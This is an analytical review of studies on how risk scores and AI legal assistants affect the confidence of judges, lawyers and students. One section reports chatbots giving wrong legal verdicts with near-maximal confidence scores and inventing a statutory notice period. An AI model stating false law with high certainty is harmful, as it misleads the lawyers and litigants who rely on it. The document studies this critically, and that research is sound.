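| Green and Chen, first experiment | Yes | Not compared | No, confident people did worse |
| Green and Chen, second experiment | Yes, except with feedback | Not compared | No relationship |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Slightly | Higher after agreement than after disagreement | Not tested |
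| Portela and colleagues | Yes, in most groups | No | Crowd workers were more confident but generally less accurate |
| Okoso and colleagues | Not among the study's measures | No clear effect of tone | Not among the study's measures |

The results suggest that people don't lose enough confidence when a more accurate tool contradicts them. They give little support to the idea that a risk score on its own makes people more confident in general.

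### Why changing an answer is not a measure of confidence

Many experiments on risk scores record only how often people change their forecasts after seeing the score. This measures reliance, and people can change an answer for reasons other than doubt. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed this by paying two groups of 20 people an extra 10 pence each time their final answer matched the tool's. These groups changed about 14 and 16 percent of their predictions, while people without the incentive changed 8 percent. The money gave participants a reason to switch even when they still believed their first answer.

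The penalty for a mistake can affect answers in the same way. Participants who lost 50 pence for wrongly predicting a new crime, but only 10 pence for failing to predict one, forecast reoffending less often even before they saw any advice. A judge who expects more criticism for releasing a dangerous man than for jailing a harmless one has a similar reason to favor detention. Green and Chen note that judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode recommendations for release, but those overrides don't measure how sure the judges were.

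In Catalonia, participants with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37 percent of their forecasts, while data scientists revised 13 percent, although the two groups began with almost the same confidence. In group discussions after the experiment, however, the professionals said that they sometimes moved toward the tool's figure but kept their own when they felt sure of it. The data scientists described a more mechanical habit of choosing a figure halfway between their own and the tool's.

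### Whether judges would respond in the same way

These experiments are arguably weak evidence about judges. Half the participants in Green and Chen's first experiment finished the tutorial, the surveys and all 25 forecasts within about 12 minutes. Participants read only a few facts about each defendant. Green and Chen acknowledge that judges have more expertise in predicting pretrial risk and usually know more about the tool.

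That expertise might not make judges' confidence more accurate. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which people with more expertise were less willing to take advice, and a 2016 survey in which fewer than 10 percent of judges believed a statistical instrument could predict risk better than they could. Judges who wrongly believe that a tool is no more accurate than they are could make the same mistake as the lay people who kept their answers after a disagreement, perhaps more often.

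Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay people by arguing that judges differ in their experience of such tools and in their attitudes to jail, which would make results hard to interpret. But researchers could balance out those differences by randomly assigning judges to see a score or not, and the greater difficulty is recruiting enough judges.

The Catalan professionals are the closest substitute for judges and lawyers in these experiments. They assess real prisoners in their work, and many had used RisCanvi. They were no more confident than lay people, and seeing a score did not make them more confident, so expertise in forecasting risk doesn't always bring high confidence. Some thought they were using the real RisCanvi, although the researchers had told them otherwise, and this may have affected how much they trusted the predictions.

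However, these professionals advise on cases and don't decide them. A judge sees their report and the RisCanvi score together, and the psychologists among them worried that judges might disregard the report and follow the score. They also said that when they fill in RisCanvi, they sometimes offset a high value on one item with a lower value on another, so that the final score fits their own view of the prisoner. A judge who finds that the report and the score agree may then mistake them for two independent opinions.

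## Confidence in findings of fact and law with an AI assistant

A finding of fact or law is often easier to check than a forecast, because the evidence for it may already be in the file. If an AI assistant reports that a debtor made her last payment in March 2021, a lawyer can check the account statement. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested an assistant designed for this kind of checking and asked its users how confident they were in each finding.

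### Law students reviewing debt cases

A court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who never answers a lawsuit. Fewer than 9 percent of defendants respond in California debt-collection cases, so court staff must check the creditor's papers with no opponent to point out defects. They often have only a few minutes per case. Researchers audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted default judgment and found four with major defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late.

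The assistant checks seven legal requirements, for example that a sworn declaration supports the balance the creditor claims. For each requirement, a language model picks out relevant quotes and tables from the case file. The software looks for each passage in the original documents and discards any that it can't find. The model then uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and an explanation with citations. The user can click on a citation to see the original page.

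After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The AI assistant was given to randomly chosen students. The students rated their confidence in each finding from 0 to 100, and a finding counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three research assistants who had studied the file.

| Average per requirement | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Difference |
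|---|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 88% | 93% | +4.9 points (p < 0.001) |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | about 72 | about 75 | +2.6 points (p = 0.11) |
| Time | about 49 seconds | about 36 seconds | −12.6 seconds (p < 0.001) |

Worledge and colleagues published the change in confidence but not the averages. They describe the rise of 2.6 points as a gain of 3.6 percent, so average confidence without the assistant was about 2.6 / 0.036 = 72. Because both figures are rounded, the true average could be anywhere from 70 to 75. The same calculation for accuracy gives 4.9 / 0.056 = 87.5 percent, close to the 88 percent average of the published results for the seven requirements.

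If the ratings are probabilities, the students were underconfident by about 16 percentage points without the assistant and 18 with it. The assistant made them more accurate without making them overconfident on average. But the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall in confidence to a rise of nearly six points (p = 0.11), so confidence may not have changed, or it may have risen as much as accuracy did.

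### Whether the students were really underconfident

The students may not have used the 0 to 100 confidence scale to report probabilities. Each finding was a choice between two answers, so a student who was guessing had a 50 percent chance of being right, but she might have rated her confidence as 0. If all the students used the scale this way, with 0 for a guess and 100 for certainty, a rating of 72 would mean an 86 percent chance of being correct. The unaided students would then have been almost perfectly calibrated, and the aided students underconfident by only about six points.

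The accuracy figures also make the task look easier than it was. Each group of students made 1,519 findings, only 105 of which concerned a requirement the creditor had failed to meet. Someone who always answered "Satisfied" would have been right 93 percent of the time, as often as the students with the assistant, but would have missed every defect. Most of the unaided students' mistakes were false alarms. When they rejected a case over the date of the last payment, they were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for students with the assistant.

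The website also marked a requirement as satisfied if a student ran out of time before reaching it. Most of these automatic answers would have been correct, which could have raised measured accuracy without making students more confident.

A student can be underconfident about single findings and still be overconfident about a whole case. A creditor must meet all seven requirements to win. If errors on different requirements were independent, the published accuracy rates imply that an unaided student would get all seven right in about 41 percent of cases, and an aided student in about 60 percent. A student who was 72 percent confident both in each finding and in the whole case would be overconfident about the case. The students rated only their individual findings, so the experiment can't show whether they made this mistake.

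### Why a citation is different from a score

A judge can check the facts used to calculate a risk score, but not the forecast itself. If an AI assistant cites a source for its answer, she can check that answer against the source.

The default-judgment assistant was right about 93 percent of the time on its own. A student who copied all its answers without looking at the citations could justifiably be 93 percent confident in each one, but would not know which were wrong. Suppose instead that she checked the citations, and that this exposed four out of five wrong answers without making her doubt any correct ones. Out of 100 answers, 93 correct ones and about one wrong one would pass the check. This would improve her resolution, because she could be about 98 percent confident in the answers that passed and would know that the other five or six were wrong.

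Some explanations don't allow such a check. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations that showed what had influenced an AI's prediction made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Knowing which words influenced an AI doesn't tell the reader whether its answer is true, whereas comparing a quoted account balance with the amount in the complaint can.

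Citations can also reassure people too much. A genuine quote may come from the wrong document, or another page may contradict it. Suppose the assistant cites a statement showing a payment in March 2021, but a later declaration gives the date as March 2019. A student who opens only the cited page will find what the assistant described and feel more confident in a wrong answer. Missing evidence is also hard to cite. If the assistant reports that the file contains no proof of the debtor's address, the student has to search the whole file to be certain.

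The results show a slight sign of this problem. Students with the assistant caught 67 percent of the defects involving the debtor's address and 76 percent of those involving the balance, compared with 75 and 82 percent for students without it. These differences come from no more than two cases each, so they could easily be due to chance. There were more defects involving the date of the last payment, and the assistant raised the share of those caught from 91 to 97 percent.

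The experiment can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw the assistant's recommendations without them. It also reports confidence only as an average. To learn whether citations protect people from false certainty, researchers would need to compare confidence in the findings the assistant got right with confidence in those it got wrong.

### Finding answers in a legal complaint

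An earlier experiment also suggests that people judge their own accuracy fairly well when they can find the answer in a document. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 US law students to read three complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. The data are from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, some saw the complaint with the words that most influenced the summary highlighted, some saw both and some saw neither.

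Highlighting alone reduced the average time by 30 percent, from about 22 minutes to 16. Accuracy was between 85 and 88 percent in all four groups, with no significant differences.

Partway through their study, Nielsen and colleagues began measuring confidence by asking students how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with the statement "I performed well on the tasks in this experiment." Among the 68 who answered, the average was 3.5 for students without AI and 4.1 for those with both the summary and the highlighting. The difference was not significant (p = 0.2), and the researchers concluded that highlighting had not made students overconfident.

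That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The gap between 3.5 and 4.1 is about half a standard deviation, which is not trivial. If the 68 students were evenly divided, each group had only 17 people, and a study of that size would miss a real difference this large about two times in three. The AI may therefore have made students feel they had done better when they had not.

Students who rated themselves higher tended to be more accurate, unlike the people who forecast reoffending in Green and Chen's experiments. Nielsen and colleagues plausibly suggest that students could tell whether they had found the relevant passage. Someone predicting an arrest gets no such signal. But the students gave one rating for the whole task, so the result doesn't show that they knew which of their answers were wrong. The researchers also chose only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had judged good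 enough to publish, so the students never saw a bad one.

### When the AI gives a wrong verdict

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested people with an AI that gave no reasons or citations and was wrong a third of the time. In their first experiment, 150 lay people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed either to guilt or to innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and participants could confirm this rating or change it to high, medium or low. The AI's rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

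Participants also gave their own judgment on the same three-point scale, either before or after they dealt with the AI's rating. These are the results for the third case:

| | Own judgment first | AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 66% | 37% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43% | 34% |

People who judged the case before seeing the AI's mistake were at first much more accurate than the other group. But when they saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, their accuracy fell by 23 percentage points, and they were no longer significantly more accurate.

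Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 gave the correct one. The remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". So the AI's error seems to have made more people doubt the correct answer than adopt the wrong one. Some doubt is reasonable when an adviser disagrees, especially since nobody had told the participants how often the AI was wrong. But most of the witness statements pointed clearly in one direction, and participants could have relied on them.

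The second experiment measured this doubt more precisely. In it, 260 Spanish-speaking participants rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI indicated guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's rating and 28 among those who had. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI indicated innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. If these ratings are probabilities, seeing the AI's wrong rating made people nine or ten percentage points less confident in the correct answer. When the AI was right, seeing its rating first made no significant difference.

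Judging the cases before seeing the AI's ratings again did not protect the final decision. Once the ratings appeared, 31 percent of those who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30 percent of the others.

Agudo and colleagues asked about confidence directly, but only in the first experiment. Before and after the three cases, participants said how confident they were that they would do the task properly and that the AI would assess guilt adequately. The answers therefore measure belief in one's general ability and trust in the AI, rather than confidence in any particular verdict. The researchers dropped both questions from the second experiment because the answers had not affected the results of the first.

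The AI's mistakes did more harm here than in the default-judgment experiment, and its lack of citations may be one reason. But this AI was also wrong far more often, and its users had no legal training. Nobody has given the same people the same cases with and without citations, which would show whether the lack of citations contributed to the harm.

### Chatbots that are sure of wrong answers

Chatbots often express great certainty when they answer questions of law. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three chatbots 60 short scenarios about Indian contract law (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). They told each chatbot to answer as a senior jurist and give a verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They counted a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 as a high-confidence error.

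| Chatbot | Correct verdicts | Errors | High-confidence errors | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 (88%) | 7 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 of 60 (77%) | 14 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 (68%) | 19 | 19 | 9.1 |

Meta AI gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 with all 19 of its wrong verdicts, so a lawyer who double-checked only its lower-scored answers would have caught none of these errors. The scores were also a poor guide to which chatbot to use, since Meta AI gave higher confidence scores than Perplexity but was less accurate. People's confidence tends to move toward the certainty an AI displays, so such scores are risky for a lawyer who can't judge the answer herself.

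The chatbots did worst on ten scenarios about recent changes in the law, mainly the 2018 amendments to India's Specific Relief Act, getting between five and seven right. One scenario depended on whether the amendments apply to older contracts. India's Supreme Court had ruled on this in 2022 but recalled the ruling in 2024, which reopened the question. Meta AI treated it as settled and gave its answer a confidence score of 10. In another scenario, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, when the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice.

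A citation would expose one of these mistakes more easily than the other. A lawyer who opens the statute will see the 30-day rule at once. But if a chatbot cites the 2022 ruling, the lawyer will find a real judgment that supports the answer, and will discover the problem only by checking what happened to the case later. So a citation that checks out can leave someone confident in outdated law.

The researchers acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect the instructions, because a chatbot told to give a definitive verdict as a senior jurist may express less doubt than usual. Newer chatbots may also make fewer mistakes.

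The researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students about their habits with AI chatbots. They didn't show the students any chatbot answers, so they didn't test whether students know when legal AI is wrong, which is the question in the paper's subtitle. About 79 percent said they had come across a case invented by an AI, and 53 percent said they only sometimes checked AI output. Students who had come across invented cases several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had.

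John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences teach students to check. But checking could also lead to the bad experiences, because a student who rarely looks up a citation will rarely discover that a case doesn't exist. Some of the 21 percent who said they had never seen an invented case may have relied on one without knowing it. If so, students who rarely check would have the least reason to be confident in AI research, but would also notice the fewest errors that might make them doubt it.

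### Pakistani judges with JudgeGPT

The largest experiment with an AI assistant in courts involved sitting judges. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it in their work;
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
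- 182 judges received only the general course.

JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and adds the ten most relevant passages to the prompt. Its answers have footnotes that judges can open to read the source. Judges who had lectures on the tool sent it an average of about 212 prompts, while those who took the general course sent about 25.

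The tool, combined with these lectures, appears to have helped courts resolve more cases. Court records are available by district but not by judge, so the researchers compared districts where many judges had received both with districts where few had. In a typical district, where about a fifth of the judges had received both, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of about 6 percent. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

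The stable appeal rate is some evidence that faster work did not lead to worse decisions. However, the records cover only one year after the first judges received the tool, and data on how often the High Courts reversed these judges were not yet available. The number of appeals also depends on how litigants react to a judgment. An assistant that helps a judge write a clearer and more persuasive judgment might discourage an appeal even if the decision is wrong.

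None of these results shows how confident the judges were in their decisions. In the surveys, judges rated their confidence in public speaking in court and in dealing with court administration, but not in their decisions. The questions about AI covered how often judges used it, whether they supported its use in their work, and whether a course on it could make them more productive. Access to JudgeGPT raised support by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, from an average of about 3.5 without it.

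Mehmood and colleagues write that the lectures on JudgeGPT "increased the judge's confidence in making a decision", but they inferred this from the prompts judges typed. They used a language model to sort the prompts by purpose. In about a fifth of them, the judge had already decided and wanted the AI only to carry out a task, such as drafting an order to acquit. Another fifth left the substance to the AI, for example by describing a case and asking whether to grant bail. The lectures appeared to increase the share of prompts in which the judge had already decided.

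A judge who types "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order" may be certain of the acquittal, or she may have serious doubts but many other cases to get through. The lectures also encouraged judges to use the tool for limited tasks such as improving a text, so the change may show only that they followed this advice. If the surveys had asked judges how likely a recent ruling was to survive an appeal, the researchers could have compared the answers across the three groups and later checked them against the outcomes of any appeals.

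## Judges' confidence in a sentence when a score is on file

No known experiment has asked judges how sure they were of a sentence both with and without a risk score. The closest study asked lay people about parole. The other evidence is judges' sentences, which don't show how sure the judges were, and interviews and surveys in which judges describe how they use scores.

### Lay people deciding on parole

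In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 lay people in the US read profiles of prisoners, decided whether to grant them parole, and rated their confidence in each decision. They made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The order of the three conditions varied. A decision counted as correct if the participant denied parole to someone who had in fact reoffended or granted it to someone who hadn't.

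| Condition | Mean confidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 16.60 | 60.2% |
| With a recommendation | 16.36 | 59.4% |
| With a recommendation and a bias chart | 16.46 | 59.8% |

The confidence figures are not percentages. The largest difference between them is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of the differences is statistically significant.

Stable confidence was the right response to this advice. The researchers deliberately made half the recommendations wrong, so the AI's agreement was no evidence that a participant was right. Participants still followed the AI in some cases, though they did not become more confident on average. They matched the plain recommendations 59 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if they had ignored the advice.

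Advice that is usually right might have affected confidence more. Confidence could also have risen when the advice agreed with a decision and fallen when it disagreed, as in the experiments on forecasts of reoffending, and the averages would not show this. The study also scored each decision as if it were a forecast, although a parole board may have other reasons to keep someone in prison.

### Judges sentencing the same offender

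In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave each of 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the offender was relatively affluent or relatively poor and whether the file included a risk assessment.

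The risk assessment made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent offender and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. This remained true after the researchers allowed for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. Their explanation is that poverty may make an offender seem less to blame for his crime but also more likely to commit another. A risk assessment may lead judges to think about the risk of another crime instead of blame.

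The results show which sentences judges chose, and a change in sentence, like a change in forecast, doesn't measure a judge's confidence. A judge who jails the poor offender after seeing the assessment may be just as confident as one who gives him probation without seeing it.

The same design could measure confidence by adding one question. Suppose 340 judges stated their confidence as a percentage, half of them after seeing a risk assessment, and their answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The study would then have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a six-point difference in average confidence between the two groups.

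### Sentences in Virginia

Virginia's records show how judges respond to scores when real people's freedom is at stake. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whose scores were just above or just below the state's cutoffs:

| Instrument | Comparison | Chance of incarceration | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent felonies | Just inside the low-risk group, compared with just outside | 6 points lower | 23% shorter |
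| Sex offenses | Just high enough to raise the recommended maximum, compared with just too low | 6 points higher | 34% longer |

Offenders just above and just below a cutoff pose almost the same risk, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the judges. It could have done so with or without changing their confidence. A judge who looks only at the cover sheet sees that an offender is in the low-risk group but not that he barely qualified. She might reasonably become surer that he will stay out of trouble, and so give him probation. Another judge might give him probation without becoming any surer, because she had wanted to all along and the recommendation brings it within the guidelines.

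Among all nonviolent offenders, shorter sentences for those with low scores offset longer sentences for those with high scores, so the overall incarceration rate did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. If the scores made judges more confident about who was dangerous, public safety did not measurably improve.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a newer study that seems more favorable. Yi-Jen Ho, the lead author, examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The "AI" in the title is the state's risk instrument. Its recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny, and shortened their jail terms by nearly a month on average. These findings are compatible with those of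 Stevenson and Doleac, who also found shorter sentences for low-risk offenders but included the longer sentences that other offenders received.

The two studies differ more over reoffending. About 14 percent of offenders reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.7 percent when judges incarcerated them instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending.

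That doesn't follow, because the judges chose whom to incarcerate. Suppose the instrument recommends probation for 100 offenders. Eighty of them have a 14 percent chance of reoffending, and the other 20 have a 26 percent chance because of something the worksheet omits, such as a recent relapse into drug use. A judge who notices the relapses and jails those 20 would produce figures like Ho's even if jail had no effect on anyone. She would have been right to think that she had relevant information the worksheet left out.

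If jail itself caused the extra offending, her overrides would have been mistakes, and any confidence in them misplaced. This is less likely because Stevenson and Doleac found that, among offenders near the cutoffs, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The gap of almost 12 points may therefore reflect judges' ability to spot risk more than the harm done by ignoring the instrument.

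### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Randomization avoids this problem. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed their trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Only in randomly chosen cases did the judge receive the PSA's scores and a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying.

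Judges usually followed the PSA's recommendations, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it did not significantly change how often judges were too strict with people who would not reoffend or too lenient with people who would. The result was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

Without a gain in accuracy, judges' average confidence shouldn't rise unless they were underconfident before. If a judge became five percentage points more confident in the 70 percent of cases where her decision matched the recommendation, her confidence would have to fall by almost 12 points in the other 30 percent to keep the average the same. The results cover judges' decisions and defendants' behavior, not judges' confidence, so they don't show whether this happened.

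Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the PSA's recommendations were unnecessarily harsh and were wrong about reoffending more often than judges deciding alone. A Dane County judge who preferred her own view to the recommendation therefore had better reason to do so than the lay people who kept their forecasts when a more accurate tool disagreed.

### Whether overrides show that judges are confident

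Judges override scores often, and it is tempting to infer that they are sure of themselves:

1. A judge who overrides a recommendation has compared it with her own view.
2. She would not choose her own view unless she thought it more likely to be correct.
3. Therefore frequent overrides show that judges are confident in their own judgment.

*Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, cites a survey by Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt of 137 judges in 37 states. Many of the judges believed that their own judgment was more accurate than a statistical risk assessment at sentencing. This is an opinion about general ability, so it doesn't show why a judge overrode a particular score.

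**Judges who never read the score.** The first premise fails if the judge hasn't looked at the recommendation. Pruss (2023, *Ghosting the Machine*) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, where a sentencing risk instrument came into use in July 2020. The instrument scores each offender from 0 to 18, but the judge doesn't see the score. A small box on the guideline form contains either "NA" or "Additional Information", which is a suggestion to order a report on the offender's background. Low-risk and high-risk offenders both get "Additional Information", so the judge can't tell from that label which kind of offender this is.

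Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. The most common reason for not consulting it was that it wasn't useful, because judges already had settled habits about when to order reports. Others had never noticed it. One judge didn't believe that the county had such an instrument and phoned a supervisor during the interview. Pruss had invited 86 judges, and those who accepted were probably more interested in risk assessment than most, so ignorance of the instrument may be even more common among judges who weren't interviewed.

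Distrust of risk instruments was usually a secondary reason for ignoring this one. Several judges ignored it even though they were enthusiastic about other instruments. Seven judges said that their own sentencing was better than other judges', but judges who hadn't seen the recommendation couldn't have rejected it in favor of their own view.

Lawyers also ignore tools without weighing them against their own judgment. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentences their clients would receive. In tests, the software predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders did. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentences. Interviews suggested that established work habits and doubts about the benefits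 kept defenders from using it. Some also distrusted the software because it lacked information they had. Only this last reason involves comparing the software's information with their own, so a defender who doesn't use the software may still be quite unsure what sentence her client faces.

Virginia's judges know their instrument better, so lack of knowledge is less of an explanation there. Garrett and Monahan sent a survey to all 161 of the state's circuit court judges in the winter of 2017 to 2018, and 85 replied. About half said they always or almost always considered the instrument's results for drug and property offenders, and another third said they usually did. About half said they gave the instrument and their own experience equal weight, and about a third said they relied mainly on experience.

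The judges also had a practical reason to depart from recommendations. Seven in ten described the local alternatives to incarceration, such as outpatient drug treatment, as "less than adequate", and 5 percent said they hardly existed. Three-quarters said more alternatives would change how they sentenced. One judge wrote that offenders in the area waited 13 weeks for a first mental health interview. A judge there might fully accept that a man is low risk, send him to jail because no program will take him, and have serious doubts about the sentence.

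Court data support what the judges said. Garrett and Monahan found that judges used alternatives to jail more often in districts with more mental health and drug treatment. Treatment accounted for a significant part of the variation between districts, but individual judges also varied. In 2016, some gave an alternative to only 7 percent of their low-risk offenders, while others gave one to as many as 85 percent. The judges who used alternatives least might be the most confident in themselves, but the survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match attitudes to sentences.

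**Leniency toward the young.** The second premise fails if the judge and the instrument are answering different questions, as when Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. To measure the effect of this leniency, Stevenson and Doleac calculated what would have happened if judges had followed the instrument completely:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | With full compliance |
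|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges thus prevented most of the increase. Overrides like these may show that a judge is confident about what a young offender deserves, but they don't show that she trusts her own forecast over the instrument's.

Ho found that when the instrument recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges rejected the recommendation more often for Black offenders, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white offenders. If unconscious bias caused some of these overrides, the judges may have felt confident for reasons they would reject if they recognized them.

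**Distrust and fear of blame.** The best evidence for the inference comes from judges who said what was wrong with a score they had read. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large US courts. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. His long criminal record gave him a high score, but she dismissed the score. Esthappan later watched her detain another man despite his low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The instrument in her court did not factor in weapons.

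In both cases, Judge Garcia had compared the score with her own view and had a specific reason to prefer her own. The argument's premises hold for overrides like these, although we can't tell from them whether she was 60 or 95 percent sure. A judge may also distrust an instrument in general, not just its score in a particular case. One judge in the Virginia survey paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." A judge who distrusts an instrument this much can still have little faith in her own forecasts.

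Other overrides seem to come from fear. Esthappan cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges became more likely to override scores in a harsh direction after prominent events, such as the arrest of a released local defendant for a violent crime. That arrest would be no evidence that the unrelated defendants now before the judges were dangerous. The news may have made judges overestimate the risk, or reminded them what could happen to their careers. A judge who detains someone to protect their own career may think that release would probably have gone well.

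Written explanations may not help separate these motives. From 2013, Kentucky required judges to give written reasons for imposing cash bail on defendants with low or moderate scores. Garrett and Monahan report that some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger".

### Whether a score provides cover without confidence

A judge who follows a score may be no more confident in the sentence than one who overrides it, because she may be following it only for the political cover that Stevenson and Doleac described. Many judges they interviewed said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

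Protection from blame can change a decision without changing a forecast. Suppose a judge sets the harm of detaining a man against the blame she would face if she released him and he reoffended. Let p be her estimate of the chance that he will reoffend, D the cost of detaining him as she sees it, and B the cost to her of being blamed. She releases him if

p × B < D, or in other words if p < D / B

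If B is five times D, she releases people whose risk she puts below 20 percent. She thinks this man's risk is 25 percent, so she would detain him. But he has a low score, so she can say that she followed the evidence, which reduces B to three times D. Her limit rises to 33 percent, and she releases him. She still thinks he has a 25 percent chance of reoffending, so she is 75 percent confident that he won't, as she was before.

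If the score had instead persuaded her that his risk was only 15 percent, she would have released him even without the protection, and her confidence would have risen to 85 percent. The court's records would look the same in either case.

A high score can have the opposite effect. Esthappan found that judges faced political risks if they released someone against a high score, but not if they were harsh with someone who had a low one. If a high score raises B to eight times D, the judge detains anyone whose risk she puts above 12.5 percent. She might then follow the instrument's advice and detain a man even though she is 85 percent confident that he would not reoffend, so following the advice would not mean that she agreed with it.

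Judges sometimes admit to using scores as cover. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, said judges sometimes cite the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". For example, when a victim wants the defendant locked up, the judge can present a release as the result of the statute and the score. The admission is fairly credible because it is unflattering. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were deciding "despite" it.

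A national survey is consistent with this. Esthappan cites DeMichele and colleagues (2019), who found that 79 percent of judges always or often made decisions consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendations, while only 63 percent always or often agreed with its scores. At least 16 percent of the judges therefore often acted in line with the tool without often agreeing with it. They may have wanted protection from blame, but local rules could also explain the gap, or the judges may have reached the same decisions for their own reasons.

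Virginia's sex offender instrument provides further but weaker evidence. It can only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet incarceration rates and sentences fell overall after courts began using it. Stevenson and Doleac considered two explanations: that judges came to see sex offenders as less dangerous, or that scores below the cutoffs gave judges political protection. They found the first less satisfying because the instrument only ranks offenders and doesn't estimate their chance of reoffending. But a ranking can also change a judge's forecast. A judge who had assumed that every sex offender was very dangerous might revise that view on learning that one offender's score was too low to raise the maximum.

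The evidence that judges use scores as cover is reasonably good, but it doesn't show that scores leave confidence unchanged. Some judges treat scores as evidence. In Esthappan's study, Judge Miller said that when a judge is going to release someone without conditions, the tool's recommendation is "going to be more accurate than your gut". Judge Williams doubted some of the data behind the scores but found very high or very low ones useful. Judges interviewed by Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021) valued scores because they replaced "fundamental uncertainty" with "statistical probability". None of these judges gave a figure for their confidence, but their comments suggest that a score can make a judge feel surer.

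Lack of time may strengthen this effect. Judge Brown told Esthappan that a score was most useful when he had rushed into court without reading the file. Even a score that mostly repeats the criminal record is new information to a judge who hasn't read that record, so he would have good reason to be more confident after seeing it. He should still be less confident than if he had also read the file, because the file might show why the score was wrong.

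A judge who regularly cites a score to defend her decisions might also grow more confident in them over time, since Heath and Gonzalez's experiments suggest that producing reasons makes people surer.

Researchers could test whether a score changes judges' confidence or only protects them from blame by asking judges for a private forecast in each case and randomly varying whether the public learns the score. If judges use scores only for protection, a low score should lead to more releases when the public will see it, but the judges' private forecasts should stay the same. If judges treat the score as evidence, their forecasts should change even when nobody else will see the score.

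## Improving calibration in judicial work

When a judge and a decision aid disagree, her confidence can help her decide whether to override it. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions on which they give opposite answers. The judge is right on 40 and the aid on 60. She feels sure on 40 of the questions and is right on 26 of those, but she is right on only 14 of the other 60. If she overrides the aid only when she feels sure, she will get 72 answers right, compared with 60 if she always follows it.

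| What the judge does | Errors when she feels sure (40 cases) | Errors when she doesn't (60 cases) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always overrides the tool | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Always follows the tool | 26 | 14 | 40 |
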